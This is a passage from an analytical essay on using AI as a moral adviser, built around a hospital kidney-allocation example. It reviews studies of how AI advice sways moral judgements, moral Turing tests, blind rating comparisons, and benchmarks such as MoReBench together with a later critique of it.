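They prefer the Socratic assistant of Lara and Deckers, which questions users instead of telling them what to do. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think it would qualify as a moral expert, because their definition includes anyone who can help people see what they have good moral reason to do. Galatolo and colleagues object that Lara and Deckers don't specify what kind of reasoning the assistant should produce. Questions can also steer people, and Landes and colleagues note that "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction. An AI that asked the committee five questions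 about the older man's urgency and none about the younger patient's future would have made an implicit recommendation.

### Adding the AI's verdict to the evidence

If an AI is reliable, a committee that refuses to consider its verdict loses useful evidence. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks how much weight such a verdict should have. According to preemptionism, the output of an AI that reliably outperforms you should replace your own reasons, because mixing in your own opinion can only make the result less accurate. Lange instead defends a "total evidence" view, on which the output is one more reason to weigh alongside your own.

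The difference can change the decision. Suppose there is a right answer, and the committee's evidence makes it 90% confident that the younger patient should get the kidney, which is odds of 9 to 1. The AI recommends the older man, and it is right in 80% of such cases, whichever patient has the better claim. The AI is therefore four times as likely to recommend him if he should get the kidney as if he shouldn't. This reduces the odds for the younger patient to 9 to 4, so the committee should still favour her, with about 69% confidence. A preemptionist committee would discard its own evidence and favour the older man with 80% confidence.

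This calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent of the committee's evidence and that the committee's confidence is justified. A preemptionist would question the committee's confidence. If the committee is right only 60% of the time when it feels 90% sure, the corrected odds are 1.5 to 4, so it should follow the AI.

Lange's view is still quite deferential. Users should defer to an AI with an established advantage unless one of four conditions holds:

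- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange's examples come from fields such as medical diagnosis, where people can measure accuracy. In the kidney case, the hospital could validate the AI's estimate of how long the younger patient can wait. The AI's judgement that urgency matters more than years gained is much harder to validate, so under the first condition the committee should usually not defer to that part of the recommendation. If the surgeon knows about antibodies that are missing from the file, the last condition applies too.

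### How far AI advice moves people

To weigh an AI's verdict in this way, people need to give it more weight when it is reliable and less when it isn't. Experiments suggest that people often fail to do this.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT had written all the advice in December 2022, but the researchers attributed half of it to an unnamed "moral advisor". They also removed the argument from half the answers, leaving only the recommendation. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was.

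| Stated adviser | Argument included | Judged pushing right when advised in favour | Judged pushing right when advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made no statistically significant difference, although among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who saw an argument rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 out of 6, against 3.49). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant to face and welcome any advice that gets them out of it. The study had no group without advice, so it does not show how many people each answer swayed. Few people also have a settled opinion about whether to push a stranger off a bridge.

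*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. In the first experiment, with 189 people, answers differed by about 13 points between those who read selfish advice and those who read altruistic advice. It made no significant difference whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a man with a doctorate in philosophy, though participants rated the man as more reliable.

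The second experiment tested whether a record of bad advice reduces an AI's influence. The 490 participants gave an initial answer and then asked a system called AdviceAI questions of their own. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then received sensible-looking advice on the original problem and answered again. On average, answers moved by 18.5 points. People who had seen the useless advice rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy and were less willing to follow it in future, but Landes and colleagues found no evidence that it had influenced them less.

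In the third experiment, 663 people were advised to sell online for the higher price. The advice came with good reasons, with only a restatement of the problem, or with absurd reasons, such as the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selling online, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about this result. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if it does.

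That conclusion may be too strong, because the good reasons added little new information. Anyone who reads the laptop problem can see that an extra $100 is useful. The experiment therefore shows that people don't need reasons to change their judgement, but not that they would ignore a fact they had overlooked, such as the daughter's offer of a kidney.

The influence of AI advice on moral decisions seems to be robust. Across four studies, *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found that AI and human advice had about the same influence, though in one study advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had little effect from either source. People who had already decided often changed their minds when the advice opposed them. When an AI and a human adviser disagreed, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed rather than who had given it.

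### A committee that believes it is only consulting

What people think of an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them. The people who had seen AdviceAI recommend potted plants said they were less willing to follow it, but its advice still shifted their answers. Members of the hospital committee might likewise say, and may believe, that they treat the AI as one voice among many, when it could be influencing them more than they realise.

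The experiments tested individuals, mostly online and on invented problems. A committee might do better, because one member can object to what another has accepted. It might also do worse, if the AI's recommendation is the first opinion members hear and nobody wants to take the time to argue with it. Good advice should influence people, but the danger is that bad advice from the same AI would influence them about as much.

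The committee can measure the AI's influence by having members each write down a choice before they see the recommendation and vote again afterwards. If the majority disagreed with the AI in 30 of 100 cases beforehand and in only 8 afterwards, the AI may have determined up to 22 outcomes. The members could then ask which fact or argument changed their minds in each of those 22 cases. Writing down a choice leaves a record of any later switch, though Wolff's results suggest it won't stop people from switching.

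The committee could also ask the AI to make the best case for each patient before asking which one it favours, or without asking that at all. The members would still have to think about the two cases, because neither would settle the matter.

### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where they are relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. Part of the reason is that a model that talks to so many people could shift opinion in a way that no single adviser could. Anthropic accepts some dependence, such as people's reliance on doctors and encyclopaedias they cannot check, as long as the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is.

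OpenAI first published a comparable document, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it since. The 2025 versions rank OpenAI's own rules above instructions from companies that build on its models, and those companies' instructions above the user's. They also tell a model to consider what users are really trying to achieve, and never to steer them in pursuit of its own agenda.

If the committee asks for a recommendation, a model can serve the request by giving one, or protect the members' ability to think for themselves by helping them decide. It could do some of both by giving a recommendation along with the best case for the other patient. But these documents describe how a model should behave, and the experiments suggest that much of the problem lies in how people respond. In the AdviceAI experiment, the system's reliability affected people's trust in it, as Anthropic hopes it will,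 but not their moral judgements. A hospital therefore needs its own safeguards, whichever model it uses.

### Conditions for each role

An AI needs more capacities, and the hospital needs more safeguards, as the committee has less opportunity to check what the AI contributes.

| Role | Capacities the AI needs | Safeguards the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting opinion | Accurate knowledge of what a given group thinks and how divided it is | A named source and date for each report; wording that cannot pass for a verdict |
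| Supplying considerations | Noticing relevant facts, seeing what reasons they give, recognising missing information, and enough weighing to put important points first | The members' own list, made beforehand; regular checks of full files for omissions; no recommendation, open or implied |
| Recommending | All of the above, plus weighing, a verdict that fits it, robustness, and revision for arguments but not for pressure | Choices recorded before and after the advice; reasons that members can check; the best case for the other patient; a named person who answers for the decision |
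| Deciding | All of the above, plus recognising moral choices unprompted, acting on its own reasoning, and stopping when told | Authority from a body entitled to give it; evidence of reliability on the same kind of case; narrow limits; time for people to intervene; a right of appeal |

When an AI reports survey results on a moral question, the committee can check them against the source, so it doesn't have to defer to the AI. The main risk is that members will mistake "most people would choose the younger patient" for advice to choose the younger patient. In the bridge experiment, a recommendation alone was enough to sway people, so the AI should state who answered the survey and when.

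**Supplying considerations.** This role largely avoids the credentials problem because members can assess each point for themselves, but the AI may still leave considerations out. Members who make their own list first can compare it with the AI's, and occasionally reading the files in full will show how often the AI misses something like the social worker's note. The ban on implied recommendations matters because a one-sided list can steer the committee as effectively as a verdict.

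**Recommending.** The committee may defer to the AI without intending to, so the hospital must find out how often this happens. Robustness matters more than in the previous roles because any effect of file order on the recommendation would directly affect the decision. The AI must also not give way to pressure, or the most insistent surgeon will get his own opinion back with the AI's apparent support. When the recommendation rests on a value judgement that nobody can validate, members should assess it as an argument and give little weight to the fact that the AI endorses it. The named person answers to the families.

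**Deciding.** Nobody assesses the AI's reasons before it acts, so people need all the evidence of its reliability in advance. The credentials problem is therefore worst in this role. Under Lange's first condition, people should not defer to an AI they have not validated, and there is no agreed standard for validating its choices between two patients with strong competing claims. A hospital could still let an AI make some narrower decisions. The AI could exclude a donor kidney of the wrong blood type, because the medical standard is clear and staff can check the result. It could also postpone a routine appointment, because staff can reverse the decision the next morning. Staff cannot reverse a transplant, so people should keep the choice between the two patients.

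## What do moral Turing tests and public ratings show?

Researchers have no agreed standard for validating an AI's moral choices, so they have often compared its answers with people's. They ask judges to guess which answer came from a machine, or to say which answer is better. Most judges have been members of the public who signed up online.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge puts written questions to a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, which limits the conversation to morality. The test is attractive because the judges don't have to agree on a moral theory first.

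One flaw in the moral Turing test is that a machine could fail by being better than the person. If an AI always asked about missing test results and the human surgeon often forgot, a judge could tell them apart. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, as Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. The judge compares how moral the two sets of answers are, and the machine passes if the judge does not rate its answers as less moral than the person's.

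Both versions use human beings as the standard, and people vary in how well they reason about morality. A machine could pass the original test by repeating common prejudices, and it could pass the comparative test because its human rival reasoned badly. The result of the original test also depends on how many guesses the testers collect. Suppose judges can identify a machine 55% of the time. With 100 guesses, the machine will pass more than four times in five, because the judges' score will not differ significantly from chance. With 10,000, it will almost certainly fail.

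Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object more fundamentally that the test rests on imitation. This leaves it open to deception and poor reasoning, even if the judges compare actions instead of words. An AI that favoured whichever patient's file came first could pass by writing a justification like a thoughtful surgeon's. Arnold and Scheutz would rather verify a system whose design is transparent and explicitly represents the norms behind its decisions. A hospital could then check whether file order affects those decisions.

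The objection is sound, but the alternative is hard to apply to LLMs because nobody can directly read what norms, if any, their billions of internal numbers contain. Others, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*, defend the test. It has some merit, since we judge other people's moral competence from what they say and do. But we usually watch people for years, often in situations they didn't expect, whereas the experiments so far have mostly shown judges a few short texts.

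Despite its similar name, the test in Sparrow's *The Turing triage test* is about moral standing. A machine would pass if choosing between saving it and saving a person were the same kind of dilemma as choosing which of two people to save.

### Blind comparisons

Aharoni and colleagues ran modified versions of both tests with 286 American adults, who read ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an action was or wasn't wrong. Half the actions were moral wrongs, such as holding a man at gunpoint to get money for drugs, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answers.

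The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent but far from unanimous. If each pair counts as +1 when a participant preferred GPT-4's passage and −1 when they preferred the student's, the median total across the ten pairs was 3 for intelligence and 1 for virtue.

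The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. The share of correct guesses ranged from 58% to 82% across the pairs, and 80% of participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one. About 70% of participants said the passages differed in word choice, and a similar share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

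Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they seemed better. The passages on the gunpoint case give some support to the idea that participants preferred GPT-4's answers partly for their substance. The student called the victim "hard-working", which the scenario doesn't mention, while GPT-4 said that the threat violated his right to safety and personal autonomy. But both passages reached the verdict that nearly everyone would reach, so we can't learn anything about hard cases from them. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

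*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a much stronger human rival, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

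The experiment can't support that headline, or the preprint's claim, quoted in Scientific American, that LLMs had in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The title of the published version mentions only perceived expertise, which is what the participants rated.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of Appiah's published answers. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out this risk in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They avoided it in their own study by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that its style would be closer to his.

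In the pilot study, online participants, business students and a small panel of ethics experts read advice from Appiah and GPT-4 without knowing its source. Those who rated one piece of advice at a time found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful, while those who saw both chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

Appiah's own explanation, reported in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026), is that the AI is persuasive and that its broad training gave it a "cultural average". If he is right, readers may have preferred GPT-4's advice because it was closer to what they already thought. A high rating would then reflect popular opinion, and would have the same weakness as Delphi's agreement with its crowdworkers.

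### When people know the source, or think they do

A hospital committee would know that its advice came from an AI. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), one of whom works at Google DeepMind, studied how people's agreement with a moral judgement relates to who or what they believe wrote it. They asked 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5 for a verdict and a written justification on 60 scenarios. Another 230 people then read samples of these responses. For each response, they said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written it. Each correct guess earned a five-cent bonus.

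Participants identified the source 64% of the time when the AI responses came from the older version and 71% when they came from the newer one. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older version's responses and add typing errors, accuracy fell below 60%. A few typing errors have no bearing on moral competence, so the test largely measured style. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how easily people would recognise a current model.

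Agreement followed a different pattern. Participants agreed more with the human responses on trivial matters. They agreed more with the AI's responses in dilemmas where someone must do harm in person, such as pushing a stranger off a bridge, though this was clear only for the newer version of the AI. Yet they agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written, regardless of who had written them.

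Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group. But the researchers didn't tell participants who had written each response, so disagreeing with a response could also have led participants to attribute it to AI. Someone who disliked a justification for pushing the stranger may have concluded that only a machine would write it. Participants did tend to disagree with responses that used words such as "lives" and "save", which people associate with weighing costs and benefits.

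To find out whether the label itself changes people's minds, researchers have to control what people know about the source. Meincke and colleagues did this in their main experiment, in which 642 people each considered five of the column's dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices favouring the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
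| The dilemma and both answers, with their sources | The more useful answer | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both answers, without their sources | The more useful answer | 53.7% |

The last two groups read identical advice and answered the same question, so the difference of about 7 percentage points is good evidence that the label matters. The larger rise, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people seeing how good the advice was, but acknowledge that the question also changed. That change matters because someone can find an AI's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person.

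In four of the dilemmas, people were less likely to choose the AI after reading the advice. These were mostly less emotional questions, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. People seem to find advice useful partly because it gives a clear verdict, but clear advice is not necessarily sound.

### High ratings and low trust

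People may rate an AI's advice highly and still distrust the AI. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read advice on dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Some participants believed all the advisers were human, and others believed they were all AI systems. Every participant saw one adviser recommend the sacrifice and another reject it.

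Across the studies, people trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They also trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the greatest total benefit. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

These findings are compatible with the high ratings in the blind comparisons. Raters judge a passage they have read, but trusting an adviser also involves predicting answers they haven't seen. A committee member might think an AI's argument for the older patient is excellent and still doubt what it would say about the next pair of patients.

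This doubt could be prejudice or reasonable caution, since most people know far more about how other people go wrong than about how an AI does. Myers and Everett's results fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know how reliable each adviser was and whether people trusted the more reliable advisers more.

Distrusting an AI adviser doesn't seem to stop people from being influenced by it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice. The AdviceAI experiment found the same gap between what people think of an adviser and how far they follow its advice.

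### What the ratings leave out

Good ratings still have some value, because advice that readers found useless or repellent would be a poor choice for a hospital. GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly did better than that. The ratings are most relevant to an AI that supplies considerations, since readers who find a point helpful can usually assess it for themselves. They are much weaker evidence for using an AI to recommend or decide.

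One reason is that in most test cases, including letters to advice columns, someone has already picked out the facts that seem to matter. If the kidney committee's AI missed the daughter's offer but argued elegantly from the remaining facts, a reader who had seen only a summary of the case would have no reason to mark the argument down.

The experiments also didn't test whether irrelevant details would change the advice. Aharoni and colleagues, for example, used only one GPT-4 answer per scenario.

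Average preferences can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose an AI gives dangerous advice on one letter in fifty and excellent advice on the others. If researchers choose 20 letters at random, the chance of missing the problem is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Even if the sample included a letter that received dangerous advice, the effect on the average would be small. That failure rate might be tolerable for a newspaper column, but a hospital would need to know about it.

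### Would experts' ratings count for more?

Meincke and colleagues recruited their expert panel because laypeople might miss subtle flaws in an LLM's reasoning. The panel consisted of four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics, and 17 of the 18 took part. Only 11 of them chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's. They preferred GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so the experts might have had a clear preference for either adviser that the study was too small to detect.

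Evidence from medicine suggests that expertise helps people detect bad advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), doctors rated diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Radiologists, the specialists in this task, rated inaccurate advice about 1 point lower than accurate advice, while other physicians rated it only about 0.4 points lower. However, the radiologists also rated advice significantly lower when they believed it came from an AI, and the other physicians did not. Experts may be better at finding mistakes but also more prejudiced about the source.

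Researchers who ask experts to rate the answers would therefore have to hide the source, and removing the names isn't enough if GPT-style phrasing gives it away. An editor could rewrite the human and AI answers in one format and at similar length, and a second person could check that the arguments were still intact. The researchers could then ask the experts to guess who wrote each answer. If the guesses were well above chance, the experts had not been blind to the source. Checking another experiment in this way may be the best use for a moral Turing test.

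*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. It describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from an ethicist's verdicts on medical cases. MedEthEx needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed.

A rating panel has a similar problem. Suppose seven of ten ethicists think urgency should decide the kidney case and three think the years gained should. An AI that recommends the older patient may get a high average because most of the panel agree with it. A different panel might rate the same answer poorly.

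Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert write down a verdict before reading any answers. They could then report ratings separately for experts who agreed with the AI and those who didn't. If the three who favoured the younger patient still found that the AI had stated the facts correctly, treated her claim fairly and drawn a conclusion that followed from its premises, that would be much better evidence of good reasoning than a high average rating.

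The experts would also need the complete file, enough time to look for omissions, and several answers to each case. The human answers should come from people who had the same file and a similar amount of time, because a surgeon's hurried note would be too easy to beat. The cases should be new to both the model and the experts, who might otherwise recognise a published answer. A guide to what a good answer must contain could make the ratings more consistent.

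Choosing the panel raises the credentials problem again, since the hospital must tell who is good at moral judgement. It can partly avoid this problem by asking the experts to identify specific faults, such as a missing fact or an invalid step, which the committee can then check. Even if the panel agreed unanimously, it would be rating only finished texts, so high marks would not show that the AI had chosen a patient for the reasons it gave.

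## How well do current models reason about moral cases?

Few studies of how language models handle moral questions use blind ratings or moral Turing tests. Of the 69 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, only 7 used some form of moral Turing test. Researchers more often give a model a fixed set of written cases and mark its answers. In the survey, 66 studies (96%) used fixed cases, and 52 (75%) compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people might accept.

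Only 3 studies (4%) tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information. Most set-ups cannot test this because they give the model one turn and require an answer.

The test cases also usually give the model the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found only one study that required the model to find those facts in a raw stream of information. They compare the usual practice to doing 99% of the job for the model and testing it on the last 1%. More than half the studies used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, while a fifth used cases from real life. About half the studies asked for justifications, but none checked whether the justification was related to how the model reached its verdict.

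Most of these tests therefore cannot tell a model that reasons well from one that, like Delphi, only predicts people's verdicts.

### When the relevant details are buried

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments that differ mainly in how much help the cases give. In the first, they gave 12 short cases from published research to six models (GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3) and to 22 members of the public, keeping the best human answer to each case. Every respondent had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

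From such comparisons, a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model estimates a score β for each respondent. The chance that a rater prefers A's answer to B's is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Kilov and colleagues set the score of the human answers to 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying relevant features, so raters would choose its answer over the human one about 58% of the time. No model scored significantly below the human answers on any of the five tasks.

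The second experiment was designed to use cases that no model could have seen and whose moral features weren't obvious. The cases came from 351 unpublished stories. Thirty were selected, GPT-4o rewrote them without morally loaded language, and an independent moral philosopher picked the best 12. In these cases, the morally relevant features were mixed with irrelevant details. This time, twelve professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 new raters compared the answers.

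The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into the chance that a rater would prefer each respondent's answer to the one from a member of the public.

| Respondent | Published cases | New cases with buried details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
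| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | Did not take part | No significant difference |

Three of the six models now did worse than members of the public at spotting what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighting it. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better than the public at identifying what further information would help. The weakness was in spotting what mattered, which an AI reading the kidney files would have to do to notice the social worker's note.

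The experiment does not show whether the drop came from the buried details in the second set of cases or from the cases being new, since the published cases may have been in the models' training data. A hospital would face both problems, because each patient's file is new to the model and full of clutter. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on cases it had helped to write.

Surprisingly, raters did not significantly prefer the philosophers' answers to the public's on any task. Kilov and colleagues infer that laypeople can reason about such cases roughly as well as professionals. But the raters were laypeople too, and they may have missed what was better about the philosophers' answers. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately. On average, about 73% of those who saw the same comparison chose the same answer, compared with a little over 60% if they had all guessed.

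### A scoring guide for each case

*MoReBench* (2025) replaces the raters' overall impressions with a checklist. The benchmark has 1,000 moral dilemmas. In about three-fifths of them someone asks for advice, and in the rest an AI has to act. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote the scoring guides, one for each case, and a second expert reviewed every guide. Each guide has 20 to 49 criteria, for a total of 23,018. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for a critical fault.

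A response's score is the share of the total weight that it earns:

score = 100 × Σ |wⱼ| cⱼ / Σ |wⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a short scoring guide for the kidney case had four criteria. The answer should say that the older patient will die within months (+3), explain how urgency compares with years gained (+3), and suggest phoning the laboratory (+2). It should not treat income as relevant (−3). An AI that mentions the urgency (3 points), suggests the phone call (2) and ignores income (3), but never compares urgency with years gained, earns 8 of the 11 points, or 73%.

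The team tested 14 models on 500 of the cases: three sizes of GPT-5, two Claude models (Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4), three versions of Gemini 2.5, two DeepSeek models, two Qwen3 models, and two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. One of the gpt-oss models also marked the responses. In a check on 100 cases, its marks agreed with an expert's about as well as a second expert's did.

All 14 are reasoning models, which write out a "thinking trace" before they answer. The team scored the traces and the final answers separately.

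| What the criteria check | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Clear, well-supported reasoning | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Integrating conflicting considerations | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Helping with the decision | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Overall weighted score | 55.0 | 72.3 |

The main results in *MoReBench* are the low scores for models' reasoning traces. These scores understate what some models can do, because companies often release only a summary of a closed model's trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 on its traces and 74.3 on its final answers. The final answers are also what a hospital committee would read. But on both traces and answers, the models did worst at explaining how conflicting considerations affect one another, which is the part of the kidney case the committee finds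 hardest.

The benchmark contains one clue to whether 72 out of 100 is a poor score. To check that the guides didn't favour either side of a dilemma, experts wrote analyses of about 500 words for 30 of the cases, some arguing for one option and some for the other. The analyses they wrote to be high in quality averaged 0.53 for one side and 0.55 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models' answers scored higher, but they averaged about 4,900 characters, which is well over 500 words, and a longer text has more chances to mention what the guide requires.

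Length makes a big difference to the results. Adjusting the scores for length moved Claude Opus 4.1 from tenth place on the traces to first. A surgeon who makes the three decisive points in a paragraph would get a low unadjusted score, although a committee with ten minutes per case might prefer her answer.

On a further 150 cases, the team told each model to reason within a given moral theory. Reasoning traces averaged 66 for Kant's ethics and 65 for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 57 for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to. A hospital that wants an AI to follow its charter should therefore not assume the AI will apply every set of principles equally well.

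### Asking models to write the guides

In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar argued that MoReBench's low scores are due more to the benchmark than to the models. Lazar also co-wrote the survey and the study with buried details, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

Zhu and Lazar first object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might contain, while the models just answered. People giving advice don't normally mention every relevant point, and leaving one out doesn't show that they are unaware of it. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the cases, asking each model for a guide with at least 20 criteria. An LLM then checked how many of the points in the human guide also appeared in the model's.

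| Model | Human points in the model's guide | Score for an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

Their second complaint concerns the guides written by human experts. MoReBench told its experts that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, rather than one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public cases against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%, and with the new wording the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

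The first result is convincing within its limits. If a model can list nearly nine-tenths of the points philosophers thought of, it has not overlooked those points through ignorance. The committee could therefore ask an AI for a full list of considerations instead of an opinion.

The lower half of the table is harder to reconcile with the claim that the models reason well. Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and in ordinary answers the small models scored about 10 to 18 points below the large ones. When the task was to write a list, the difference almost vanished, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models know enough about morality. They may be right, but the result also suggests that the task measures recall. A model can write "considers the effect on the patient's family" without knowing whether or how much the effect matters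 in this case. The instructions also named the kinds of criteria to include, and a list of 20 or more general points will match much of what any expert writes.

The points that only the models or only the philosophers made fit this reading. Zhu and Lazar chose 100 cases because they favoured the human guides. On these cases, 11 models together made 5,748 points that the philosophers hadn't, while the philosophers made 2,542 that the models hadn't. Nearly half of the models' extra points were classed as practical wisdom or framing, and many required concrete steps or a link between the reasoning and the conclusion. Only 15% of the models' extra points concerned consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 36% of the philosophers'.

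One of the cases asks whether a music journalist should write a tribute to a band after credible allegations against its singer. GPT-5.4's guide included advice to consult an editor and recognise that the investigation was still under way. The philosopher pointed out in their guide that the other band members might be blameless, and that another journalist would probably write the piece anyway. The model's points are sensible, but most of them would suit almost any story about an allegation, whereas the philosopher's are specific to this case.

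Rewriting the criteria creates a similar problem. In a case about a patient who is reluctant to take medication, one original criterion credited an answer for saying that refusing would leave the therapist unsure how to proceed. The new version credits an answer for addressing the practical implications of declining. This is fairer to answers that reason differently, but a vague remark can also satisfy it. In the kidney case, "notes that the daughter may be able to donate" might become "considers alternatives to this transplant", and an AI that had missed the social worker's note could then meet the criterion by mentioning dialysis.

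For five models examined more closely, scores on the rewritten criteria rose from 52–59% to 94–97%. Criteria that nearly every answer meets do little to separate good reasoning from bad. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 overall, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2 and just below Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2.

The 44% figure also depends on which judge applies the rule. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three AI judges that Zhu and Lazar compared, and it also failed 31% of the model-written criteria. All three judges agreed in failing 24% of the human-written criteria and 6% of the model-written ones. The human guides seem to break the rule more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and no person checked the judges' decisions on anything close to the full set.

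Zhu and Lazar have shown that MoReBench's scores are weak evidence against the models, but not that the models weigh considerations well. They acknowledge that their results cover structured dilemmas, not messier settings in which a model must work out for itself what matters.

### Stories that should make no difference

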